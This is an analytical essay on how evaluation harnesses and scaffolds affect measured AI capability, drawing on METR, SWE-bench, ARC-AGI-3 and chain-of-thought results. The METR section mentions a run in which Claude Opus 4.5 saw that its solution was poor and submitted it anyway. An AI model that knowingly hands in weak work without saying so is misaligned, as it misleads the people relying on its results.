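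METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares those two harnesses with METR's usual ones, ReAct and Triframe, on its newer set of tasks. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. In Triframe, one copy of the model advises, several propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The harness then carries out only the highest-rated action. Claude Code and Codex have much longer prompts and tell the model to keep to-do lists.

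METR ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Triframe and Codex. To judge whether the differences were real, it bootstrapped the results, resampling them at random many times and recalculating the time horizons. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, nearly an even split. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which suggests Codex may have done worse, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

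METR looked for faults in its own test. It reran Claude Code with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, and the result barely changed. The commercial harnesses may have done worse because people normally use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, realised at the last step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version meant for Codex, but doubts that switching to GPT-5-Codex would have more than doubled the time horizon.

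For these two models, the extra engineering in a commercial harness made no measurable difference on long tasks that an agent does alone. That favours the weights view, but with two caveats. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so the best choice between METR's own harnesses may depend on the model. METR was also comparing commercial harnesses with ones that already worked well, which explains how Claude Code could show no measurable gain here but a large one over CORE-Agent on the old CORE-Bench.

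### Whether the gains last

Some people expect better models to make most scaffolding unnecessary, and SWE-bench is their best example. The SWE-bench team (2025) recalls that the best score was a couple of percent when it created the benchmark in 2023, and that its harness SWE-agent raised this to as much as 20% with the models of early 2024. At that time, building an agent largely meant working around models' silly habits, such as repeating a command that had just failed.

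The team later started a leaderboard that compares models by giving each one only a command line and what SWE-bench calls "just a simple ReAct agent loop". In September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in this minimal harness, with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI less than a point behind. A more elaborate harness could add at most three points to Opus 5's score. The weights now seem to contain the habits that engineers once had to write into the harness.

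This is strong evidence about SWE-bench but weaker evidence about anything else. The tasks come from public code, so models may have seen some of the solutions in training. The 20% and the 97% also come from different selections of the tasks. On any fixed benchmark, the gain from a harness has to shrink as scores approach 100%.

The opposing side expects stronger models to take on harder tasks, where scaffolding matters again. Donahue argues that the gap between harnesses isn't narrowing. Across the tally, the gap is about 2.6 points wider for models released a year later, and it is no smaller for stronger models. But the data include no models released after October 2025, and Donahue gives no margin of error for either trend.

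The most direct check is to compare the same two harnesses across generations of models. On the old CORE-Bench, Claude Code's lead over CORE-Agent grew from 18 points with Sonnet 4 to 24 with Sonnet 4.5, and a 9-point deficit with Opus 4.1 became a 36-point lead with Opus 4.5. On the corrected version, an 8-point lead with Opus 4.5 became an 8-point deficit with Opus 4.6, which solved every task in CORE-Agent and so could not have scored higher there. The corrected version has better tasks, but 8 points is only three tasks. METR's earlier tests of Claude Code and Codex, going back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 in April 2025, found no major improvement over its own harnesses, so there was no large advantage for newer models to reduce.

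Wang and colleagues found conditions in which evolving a harness did help. They also tested long games, including ARC-AGI-3, where models have to work out unfamiliar rules, receive detailed feedback and still have plenty of room to improve. They started from well-engineered harnesses and gave each method the same budget. Revising the harness for each game scored 80% higher than repeated attempts in a fixed harness on ARC-AGI-3, and 11% higher on another set of games. These are relative gains, so the 80% may be a modest number of points on a hard test, but extra attempts can't explain it.

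## One model, two harnesses: the ARC-AGI-3 results

Wang and colleagues got real gains on ARC-AGI-3 by revising the harness. In 2026, the benchmark's makers and a model's developer argued publicly about which harness is fair. Mike Knoop and François Chollet founded ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the benchmark, in 2024. The benchmark's games are new to every player, so a model has to learn during the test, and its performance depends heavily on what the harness lets it remember.

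### Games without instructions

Each game uses a 64 by 64 grid of cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which rewinding creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, so the player has to plan runs in which ghosts hold switches open.

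According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games. It uses another 55, called semi-private, to test commercial models through the developers' servers, and keeps a further 55 fully private.

The score rewards learning quickly. For each level, ARC Prize compares the number of actions the model took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, which is roughly what the median successful first-time player needed:

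$$\text{level score} = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

A model that takes 100 actions where people need 10 gets 1% for the level. Each level is weighted by its number, so level 6 counts six times as much as level 1. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels of a six-level game and then gets stuck scores 6/21 for the game, or about 29%. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on those levels, it scores about 7%. The overall score is the average across games, with a maximum of 100%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score near 100% is well above typical human play.

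### The case for a plain harness

ARC Prize wants to test how a model handles games it hasn't been prepared for, like a person who arrives at the testing centre knowing nothing about them. It therefore distrusts harnesses that contain their builders' knowledge. To show how much such a harness can raise a score, it released one that gets 100% on the public games by replaying moves people had made.

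A harness can also contain general knowledge about this kind of game. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with a harness from Duke University and 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. Neither game was among the three that the researchers worked from, so the harness helped on one new game but not the other. ARC Prize nevertheless concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to unseen games.

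ARC Prize told every model, in the same short prompt, that it was playing a game and should try to win, and gave it no tools. ARC Prize's software also had to select what the model saw before each move. In April, ARC Prize described this as testing without a harness, and in July The Decoder reported that official scores count only the language model's own performance. But by September, ARC Prize was calling the software the Standard harness.

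### Two settings

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games in July 2026. This puzzled the company, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* had already traced earlier low scores to the models, after ARC Prize staff used coding assistants to go through 160 replays. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it. GPT-5.5 often named the right idea without committing to it. In one game it noticed that objects moved as mirror images, then moved on to comparisons with Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

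OpenAI examined what the official harness kept between moves. Suppose that on move 12 a model works out in its private reasoning that a key rotates an object only when the object touches a wall, and plans to test a second wall next. On move 13, the harness shows it the boards, its past moves and any brief notes it wrote, but not that reasoning. The model has to work out the rule again, or it may try something else. We would probably expect a player in that position to drop good ideas, as GPT-5.5 tended to do.

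The other problem was that the harness discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One board takes up 4,096 characters, so the model could see about 42 boards at most. Among the runs of the public games described below, the one with the fewest actions averaged 265 per game. Even a model playing that well would have been unable to see most of the game by the end, including the early moves where it learned what the keys do.

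OpenAI first kept Sol's reasoning, and Sol then spent less time thinking before each move and followed more coherent strategies. OpenAI also compacted old messages instead of deleting them, which raised the score further and saved more tokens. OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each change, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Together, the changes raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

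The scoring rule magnifies such gains because it squares the ratio. A model that took 41% fewer actions on the same levels would nearly triple its score without solving anything new. But Sol did solve new levels. It also used less computation, so its improvement can't be explained by a bigger budget, which explained much of the gain from the evolved harnesses that Wang and colleagues tested on Terminal-Bench.

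Memory couldn't have fixed every failure in the replays, because a model that keeps its earlier reasoning also keeps the mistakes in it. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. It carried a version of that theory into the second level and never recovered.

### Astra's two scores

On 3 September, ARC Prize published results for OpenAI's next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own methods of managing context, which for Astra means keeping its private reasoning and compacting long conversations. ARC Prize ran both on the semi-private games at six settings of reasoning effort:

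| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter harness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

The adapter added 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and more than 80 at low effort, so its effect depends heavily on a setting that doesn't change the weights. Scores varied greatly with reasoning effort in the Standard harness but hardly at all with the adapter, where every score was close to 100%. ARC Prize based each score on a single run, so the small differences among the adapter scores may be due to chance.

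Every adapter run also cost less than every Standard run. When both harnesses solved the same game at the same effort, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens. Among adapter runs, more thinking lowered the total cost, probably because the model needed fewer moves.

ARC Prize doesn't explain why Astra did better in the Standard harness with no reasoning than with low reasoning effort. With private reasoning switched off, the model may think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may think privately instead and lose the result after each move. The adapter still added 61.5 points with no reasoning, when the model should have had little private reasoning to preserve, which suggests that compaction is also important.

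Astra's score of 62.7% depended on how well it took notes. It invented a compact shorthand to record the positions of objects, what each control did and the order of its planned moves. One note listed, in order, three changes to make to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise. The Standard harness therefore tests, among other things, how well a model takes notes for its own later use.

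### PRO-LONG and the code sandbox

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that gives it much more than memory. Fox and colleagues at Duke built it on ordinary coding assistants. The harness writes every board, action and outcome to a log file, and the model searches the file with code instead of reading it all. The harness has a prompt of about 30 lines and uses no helper models.

Fox and colleagues compared PRO-LONG with the same assistants without the log and found that the log added an average of 18 points on the public games across three models. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games in PRO-LONG, compared with 0.43% on the semi-private games in the official harness. Claude Fable 5 reached 97.4%, but that was the better of two runs, in a test that allowed more actions than the others. On the dungeon game NetHack, scores with the log were up to 2.2 times those of the plain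 assistant. That is fairly good evidence that keeping a full log is a general technique, not one specific to ARC-AGI-3.

The models also used code to check their understanding. In one game, Fable 5 wrote a simulator of the rules as it understood them and replayed its logged actions through it. When the predicted boards didn't match the recorded ones, it revised a rule. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat, another for moving patrols, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened.

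ARC Prize says we should read PRO-LONG results as the "combined performance of the model and its tools", because its human testers had no scratch pad or code interpreter. That is a fair warning about comparing Astra with people. Astra worked out the rules and wrote the programs itself, and the sandbox only ran them. But exact calculation over thousands of possible moves is a real advantage, and a person with the same sandbox might also have done better.

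### Which test is fair

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a human can as efficiently as a human, should be able to solve the games with this minimal interface. It also argues that because the interface is identical for every company's model, the comparison doesn't reward the company with the best engineers. In its view, the adapter instead measures how well a model does with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize said in September that it would publish both results and label them.

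OpenAI argues that a test should use a model as its developer trained and deployed it. For OpenAI's own models, that means keeping their reasoning and compacting long conversations. It recommends comparing models under those settings, and says it has seen other public benchmarks produce low scores because their harnesses discarded the reasoning. The July experiment supports this argument.

The comparison with human test-takers partly supports OpenAI. ARC Prize's testing policy aims to give humans and AI the same procedure, so that nobody has extra information or strategy. A person at the testing centre has no code interpreter, which counts against PRO-LONG. But that person does remember their reasoning from one key press to the next, and in this respect the adapter is closer to the human test than the Standard harness is.

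ARC Prize could reply that her memory is in her head, whereas someone has to build the model's, and that an AGI shouldn't need this kind of outside help. The results are also harder to trust because ARC Prize can't read the reasoning that the adapter carries forward. When each developer brings its own methods, a tester can't easily tell a better model from better engineering.

However, the Standard harness doesn't fully remove this problem. ARC Prize accepts that a company may already use tools behind its own interface, where testers can't see them, and expects the best harness ideas to move behind that interface too. It gives the example of chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into its o1 model. If compaction goes the same way, people will eventually treat it as part of the model.

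Noqta reports that Chollet would prohibit harnesses made specially for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. The adapter satisfies that rule, while the harness that replays human moves clearly doesn't. PRO-LONG is harder to classify because it was tested on this benchmark but also works on NetHack.

### "From a harness, not the model"

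The press gave most attention to the 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra with no reasoning in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the Standard harness by 34 points. It also corrected its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because those scores came from different harnesses. In the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%.

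This correction is right, but the headline goes too far. The adapter gives Astra its earlier reasoning and a summary of the conversation. It contains no game rules or solutions, and OpenAI wrote its general features for all customers. If Astra's high score came from the adapter, other weights should also score high with it, but Sol had the same two features in July and scored 38.3%.

Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones, so this isn't an exact control. In April, ARC Prize described the private games as much harder, but its testing policy now says that the public ones are. ARC Prize expects one system's scores on the two sets to be within 15 points of each other. Even with 15 points added, Sol would reach only about 53%. Both the weights and the adapter were necessary to reach 99.9%.

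The coverage was also unclear about what kind of help the adapter gives. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, describes a harness as a set of tools the model can use, which is true of PRO-LONG but not of the adapter. Forlini found that OpenAI's figure for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 changed from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.99% in the published post. The 98.6% figure matches ARC Prize's score at maximum effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best result at any effort, as its post says it does when reporting scores.

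A fair comparison between July and September also requires that the official harness stayed the same. The November 2026 version of ARC Prize's testing policy defines the Standard harness without mentioning any change. ARC Prize's April prompt already said that a model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn, which fits the September description of notes that a model chooses to keep. OpenAI's account of old messages disappearing fits less well with notes that last "throughout the environment", unless the model keeps copying them forward. ARC Prize most likely renamed the old harness, but its descriptions don't rule out a change in how much the model can see.

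### The 30% model that reached 100%

In August, NVIDIA reported that its agent system, AVO, had raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100%. ARC Prize measured that baseline, 30.16%, on the semi-private games at high reasoning effort (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026), whereas NVIDIA ran the public games at a different reasoning setting. NVIDIA warns readers not to treat the difference between the scores as a measure of AVO's contribution, though its own subtitle encourages that reading.

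NVIDIA originally built AVO to speed up code for its processors. One part saves earlier results and reasoning, and another redirects the agent when it repeats unproductive attempts. On ARC-AGI-3, AVO received each board as text and completed all 183 public levels in 6,624 actions. But NVIDIA based parts of AVO's connection to the games on VISTA, a system others had built for this benchmark. VISTA had also completed all 183 levels with Opus 5, in 7,542 actions.

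Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a third success with Opus 5, in a general harness that borrows PRO-LONG's log. The agent wrote 734 scripts across the 25 public games. Like NVIDIA, Strands Agents compares its score with the official 30.16%, which is an unequal comparison.

The agreement between these systems is good evidence that Opus 5 can finish the public games with memory and code. It is weaker evidence about how it would do on unfamiliar games, because the public ones had been available for months and people could design harnesses with them in mind. For this reason, ARC Prize keeps public-set scores off its official leaderboard.

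Newer models have reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37% in September, Gemini 4 Argon at 97.46% in October, and, in November, Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%. The table gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness, although ARC Prize promised to label them. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 matches the adapter score, so the others may be adapter scores too. If so, at least three companies' features now bring their best models close to the maximum. Other recent models are still far behind, including Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and Inkling 2 Small at 2.55%.

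### Describing 62.7% and 99.9%

On the weights view, Astra could already play these games at the higher level, but the Standard harness made it harder to show that skill, just as a dark room makes Kevin misjudge vases. This is one of the better cases for the weights view, because everything the adapter carries forward came from Astra's own play. On this view, the 62.7% reflects both skill at the games and skill at taking notes. But some people will want to count note-taking as part of the ability to learn a new game.

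On the system view, ARC Prize tested two systems, and each score is correct for the system it measured. A company that connects Astra to its own software in a way that discards reasoning will have something like the first system, whatever the second can do. OpenAI's advice to customers about which settings to use makes sense only if the two systems really differ.

The relative view fits ARC Prize's practice best, since it publishes a score for each class of scaffold. A capability claim also has to include the budget. With a limit of $20,000 per run, no Standard run in the table qualifies, but four adapter runs do, including the one that scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's testing policy sets the limit at $10,000 per run, and all twelve of Astra's runs exceeded it.

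## Jump in capability or late measurement

ARC Prize published Astra's 62.7% and 99.9% scores on the same day, so nobody had to decide when the gain happened. Usually a better scaffold appears months or years after the weights, and anyone charting AI progress has to date the gain to either the day the scaffold appeared or the day the weights did. The same results can look like steady improvement with one date and a sudden jump with the other.

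### Two curves

Suppose we follow one benchmark over time. The system curve at a date $t$ is the best score that any weights and scaffold reach together, provided that both exist by $t$. The weights curve at $t$ is the best score that anyone ever gets from weights that exist by $t$, even with a scaffold that somebody writes later. In symbols, let $W_t$ and $S_t$ be the weights and scaffolds that exist by date $t$, and let $T$ be the day on which someone draws the chart:

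$$\text{system}(t) = \max_{w \in W_t,\ s \in S_t} \text{score}(w, s)$$

$$\text{weights}_T(t) = \max_{w \in W_t,\ s \in S_T} \text{score}(w, s), \qquad T \ge t$$

Both curves need limits on the scaffolds and the budget. Otherwise a scaffold could include an answer sheet, and the weights curve would reach 100% as soon as a model could copy.

In the January and June case, the system curve is at 20 in January and 60 in June. A weights curve drawn in January is also at 20. If someone redraws it in June, it is at 60 for both months, because the June harness raises the January value too.

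The weights curve is never below the system curve, because it reflects the best of at least as many scaffolds. The two always meet on the day someone draws them, because later scaffolds don't exist yet. The latest points on the weights curve are therefore probably too low. Last week's count of infections usually looks low for a similar reason, since many of the people who caught the disease haven't taken a test yet.

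A leaderboard differs from both curves because it lists only measured scores. It can fall behind even the system curve if nobody has tested an existing combination of weights and scaffold.

### Chain-of-thought prompting in 2022

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems. One asks how many bags Jean can fill with two lollipops each if she has 30 and eats 2. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight solved problems in the prompt before each question. In standard prompting, each solved problem consists of a question and its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, it also includes the working. The weights stayed frozen, and the scores changed a great deal:

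| Model | Answers only | With working |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM, 8 billion weights | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM, 62 billion weights | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM, 540 billion weights | 17.9% | 56.9% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion weights | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% | 63.1% |

If prompts are the only scaffolds allowed, the system curve for the largest version of PaLM, a Google model, stays at 17.9% from the end of training until somebody shows the model worked solutions, then jumps to 56.9%. The weights curve, drawn with hindsight, is at 56.9% from the day training ended. The flat stretch was probably short, because PaLM and these versions of GPT-3 and Codex were all new in 2022.

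Later scaffolds raised PaLM's score again. Wei and colleagues corrected its arithmetic slips with a calculator and got 58.6%. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), PaLM reached 70% with self-consistency, in which the model solves each problem several times and the most common answer is used. If we allow these scaffolds too, PaLM's point on the weights curve rises from 17.9% to 70% without further training.

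The three sizes of PaLM show how progress can build up unnoticed. Suppose Google had trained them a year apart, from smallest to largest. Someone who tested them with answers only would have seen a gain of 13 points from a 68-fold increase in size, and might have concluded that size hardly helped. When the models wrote out their working, the gain was 53 points.

The smallest PaLM did slightly worse when it showed its working, and Wei and colleagues found that small models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, so the prompt can't have supplied the skill by itself. They also tested the prompt on LaMDA, another Google model, which scored 6.5% with answers only and 14.3% with working. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots instead of working, so writing more tokens didn't help unless they contained reasoning, and 6.1% when it wrote the working after the answer. When other people wrote the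 worked examples in the prompt, including some from outside the research team, it scored between 12.6% and 17.6%. The prompt evidently showed the model how to answer, and most of the ability to do so came from the weights.

The best earlier score on GSM8K was already 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that researchers had fine-tuned on such problems and combined with a verifier, a second model that rates candidate answers. The system curve allows any combination of weights and scaffold, so chain-of-thought prompting raised it from 55% to 63.1%, a gain of about 8 points. Codex's 43-point jump appears only on a curve that leaves out fine-tuned models and verifiers.

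Wei and colleagues describe their result both ways in one sentence. They write that the method "appears to expand the set of tasks" that models can perform, which fits the system view. They then restate this by saying that standard prompting gives only "a lower bound on the capabilities" of the models, which fits the weights view.

### What "it was already there" can mean

The claim that an ability was already there covers several different situations. In the simplest, people were already using the scaffold, but the testers left it out. For example, OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compacted its long conversations in ChatGPT and Codex before anyone tried those settings on ARC-AGI-3, where they raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. Apart from the code that connected them to the games, the weights and the scaffold already existed, so even the system curve should have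 been at 38.3% or higher, and only the published score was wrong.

This is late measurement on every view. Someone who thinks capability belongs to the whole system can agree, because the official test measured a different system from the one in ChatGPT.

Chain-of-thought prompting was different, because most people weren't using it, but it was easy to find. It needs only a few solved problems, and Wei and colleagues say they didn't refine theirs by trial and error. Others had already found similar methods. Some GPT-3 users got better answers by asking for reasoning soon after the model's release in 2020, and Nye and colleagues had models write intermediate results in a "scratchpad" in 2021.

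I count this mostly as late measurement. If, on the relative view, we allow any prompt that a competent person would try within a week, then PaLM could plausibly solve 57% of the problems before anyone had tested it. But the ability was no use until someone wrote the prompt, so the system curve should show a later date.

Hindsight also makes it hard to judge how easy something was to find. Wei and colleagues tried to write worked examples that would get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two of them failed despite their best efforts, but a third wrote a prompt that solved the task perfectly. If only the first two had tried, they might have concluded that the model couldn't do it. If several people find something independently, soon after they get access to the model, that is better evidence that it was easy to find.

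Other scaffolds are more inventive. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft. Voyager writes code for each action, saves it in a library, and combines saved actions into harder ones. Another part of the scaffold sets it tasks that suit its current skills. The paper also describes an agent that connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment to synthesise chemicals.

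Here "late measurement" is misleading. GPT-4's weights contributed a great deal, but so did the people who designed the agent, and the synthesis also required equipment. The materials for a telescope existed long before anyone built one, but it would be odd to say that people could already see Jupiter's moons. On the weights curve, the result is credited retroactively to GPT-4, but this shows only that GPT-4 was one of the ingredients.

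The boundary between finding a scaffold and inventing one is blurry and will shift as models improve. GPT-5.4-mini raised its own score on theory-of-mind questions from 0.488 to 0.762 with a harness it wrote. If a model can write in an hour a scaffold that would take an engineer months, anyone with that model can easily find the scaffold. The case for dating an ability to the end of training weakens as the search for a scaffold takes more time and skill.

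### The step from one model to the next

The choice of harness also affects how much better a new model looks than an old one. In July, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games at high reasoning effort in the official harness. In September, ARC Prize reported that Astra at high effort scored 54.8% on the same set in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness. Astra's lead is therefore about 25 points or about 70, depending on which of its scores is used. Only the 25-point gap compares the two models in the same harness, and even there "high effort" may mean different things at different companies.

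OpenAI's models show the difficulty more clearly. In the shared harness, Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and Astra 62.7%, a step of 55 points. To find the step with the adapter, we would need Sol's adapter score on those games, which ARC Prize's report on Astra doesn't include. The adapter makes the step smaller if Sol would have scored more than 45% with it, and larger if Sol would have scored less. We can't use Sol's 38.3% here because it comes from the public games.

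The adapter also hides some of the difference between strong models. Astra scored close to 100% with it at every effort level, so even a much better model could hardly score higher.

ARC Prize calls Astra a "step-function change in frontier model capabilities". The rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, which did not depend on the adapter, supports this. But ARC Prize also noticed that a leading model tends either to understand a game and play it about as efficiently as a person, or not to understand it. If so, a modest improvement in working out rules could turn many near-zero scores into near-perfect ones, and a gradual improvement in skill could produce a sudden jump on this benchmark.

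### Converting a scaffold's gain into training compute

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare, since 10 points may mean little on one benchmark and a lot on another. Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit. They ask how much more computing a developer would have had to spend on training to get the same improvement without the scaffold. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

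1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of computing $C$, without the scaffold.
2. Measure the score of the same model with the scaffold.
3. Estimate the amount $C'$ that it would take to train a model that gets this higher score without the scaffold.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

With chain-of-thought prompting, the 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM scored 29.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, while the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9% without it. Google had trained both on the same amount of text, so the larger model took about nine times as much computing to train. The prompt therefore helped about as much as a ninefold increase in training compute, and probably more, since the smaller model scored 12 points higher.

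Here are some of their other estimates, leaving out methods that further trained the model that answers the questions:

| Scaffold | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | Language understanding (SuperGLUE) | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Solved examples in the prompt | Two other question sets | About 2 | 5 to 50 times as much |
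| Chain of thought | GSM8K | About 9 | Up to 10 times as much |
| Tree-search agent | Programming (HumanEval) | More than 10 | About 80 times as much |

The tree-search agent, called LATS, tries several solutions, tests them and explores further from the promising ones. GPT-3.5 running in this agent beat an ordinarily prompted GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published how much computing power it used to train either model, so the figure of 10 comes from outside estimates.

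These scaffolds improve results by using extra computing on every answer. That is worthwhile for a single hard question but can be wasteful for a billion easy ones. A developer who trains a larger model instead does most of the extra computing once, during training, and usually improves performance on many more tasks.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and have little confidence in any single estimate. They made a second estimate for chain-of-thought prompting from Anthropic's published results on eight tests. On seven, the gain was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of algebra questions, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the calculation gave a meaningless answer. They think the earlier figure was too high because Google had trained its largest PaLM on too little text for its size. Most of the other tests also involved less mathematics, which is where chain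 of thought helps most.

The measure also depends on how much extra training would have helped. The plain scores of the two larger PaLM models rose by 8.3 points for about nine times the computing. If that trend continued, plain prompting would need about 26,000 times more computing to reach 56.9%:

$$\left(\frac{540}{62}\right)^{39.0/8.3} \approx 26{,}000$$

That figure is implausibly large because plain prompting barely improved with model size, and dividing by a small improvement produces a huge ratio. Davidson and colleagues got a similarly implausible estimate of 1.2 million on a mathematics test for one combination of fine-tuning and voting.

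The measure fails completely when a bare model can't attempt the task. For example, no amount of training lets weights operate laboratory equipment they aren't connected to. So the measure works fairly well for prompts, which are the easiest scaffolds to describe as revealing an ability, but not for the scaffolds that required the most invention.

### Steady or sudden progress

People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether its abilities will grow gradually or leap ahead within months or even weeks. Gradual progress would give companies and governments time to find problems in weaker systems before building stronger ones. Both sides use charts of past progress, so they need to agree on what the charts show.

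Imagine, with invented scores, that a company releases one model a year and somebody then discovers a scaffold that works with all three:

| Year | Event | System curve | Weights curve, drawn in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Model A | 20 | 30 |
| 2024 | Model B | 25 | 50 |
| 2025 | Model C | 30 | 70 |
| 2026 | New scaffold | 70 | 70 |

The same results can be used to argue that progress was sudden or gradual. The system curve rose by 5 points a year and then jumped by 40, which looks sudden, but someone who expects gradual progress can say that the models had improved by 20 points a year and that the jump only revealed it.

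The system curve is sometimes smoother than the weights curve. PaLM's scores on GSM8K rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, 58.6% and 70% as people improved the scaffold. The system curve spreads those gains over several discoveries, while the weights curve puts them all on the day training ended. If many small scaffold improvements follow each major training run, the system curve will look gradual and the weights curve will rise in steps. Each side could therefore cite either curve, depending on the period.

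*From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), a well-known forecast in former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, divides AI progress into three parts. Aschenbrenner estimates that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about 3.2, and that better algorithms add about as much again. The third part, which he calls "unhobbling", is fixing obvious things that hold models back, for example with chain-of-thought prompting, tools and scaffolding.

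He describes unhobbling as "unlocking latent capabilities", which implies the ability is already in the weights, but also as "leading to step-changes in usefulness", which is about systems. His chart of steady growth covers only the base models, while his prediction that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 also depends on unhobbling. A reader who sees only the chart might therefore expect smoother progress than he does.

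Unhobbling also includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model partly on people's ratings of answers. This produces new weights, so by our definitions the gains belong to the new model from the start. Chain-of-thought prompting doesn't change the weights, and only in hindsight can we credit its gains to the model as it was at the end of training. Using one term for both makes it harder to tell how much of the progress came from scaffolds.

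His growth rate for training compute gives a rough idea of how big a jump a scaffold causes. At 3.2 times a year, a ninefold gain is worth almost two years of growth:

$$\frac{\log_{10} 9}{0.5} \approx 1.9 \text{ years}$$

Davidson and colleagues' lower estimates, between 1.2 and 2, correspond to about two to seven months of growth in computing. So chain-of-thought prompting may have produced roughly two years of growth at once on grade-school mathematics, and much less on most of the other tests. These times halve if we count better algorithms as well as more computing.

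Forecasters can avoid much of the confusion by specifying the harness in advance. Suppose someone predicted in August that OpenAI's next flagship model would score above 80% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games. The prediction would be right by Astra's adapter score but wrong by its Standard score. Unless the forecaster had specified the harness, they could choose whichever score suited them.

A forecast about the weights curve also needs a closing date, because otherwise people can always claim that the right scaffold hasn't appeared yet. A forecaster might write that models released by the end of 2027 will reach 80% on a certain test by the end of 2028, in some harness that costs less than $10 per task and contains no answers to the test. Anyone can then check the forecast on that date, whether they think the capability belongs to the weights or to the whole system.

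### Neglected scaffolds

Even if the weights improve steadily, systems can improve suddenly after a period when people neglected scaffolds. Suppose companies spend billions of dollars on training and only millions on finding better ways to use the models. Cheap improvements then go undiscovered for years, and the gap grows between what the weights make possible and what systems achieve. People who work on AI safety call this unused potential an overhang.

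When AI becomes valuable enough, companies also start spending heavily on scaffolds. They quickly make the cheap improvements, and the system curve catches up with the weights curve while the weights are still getting better. If they had spent the money earlier, they would have made the same improvements one at a time, with weaker models.

This makes early work on scaffolds look better for safety than one might expect. Suppose it brings every ability forward by a month now, but uses up improvements that would have saved companies two weeks later. AI would still arrive two weeks sooner overall. But a week of preparation is probably worth more once strong systems exist, because researchers can study their actual failures and governments tend to act on abilities they can see. The two weeks gained later could be worth more than the month lost now.

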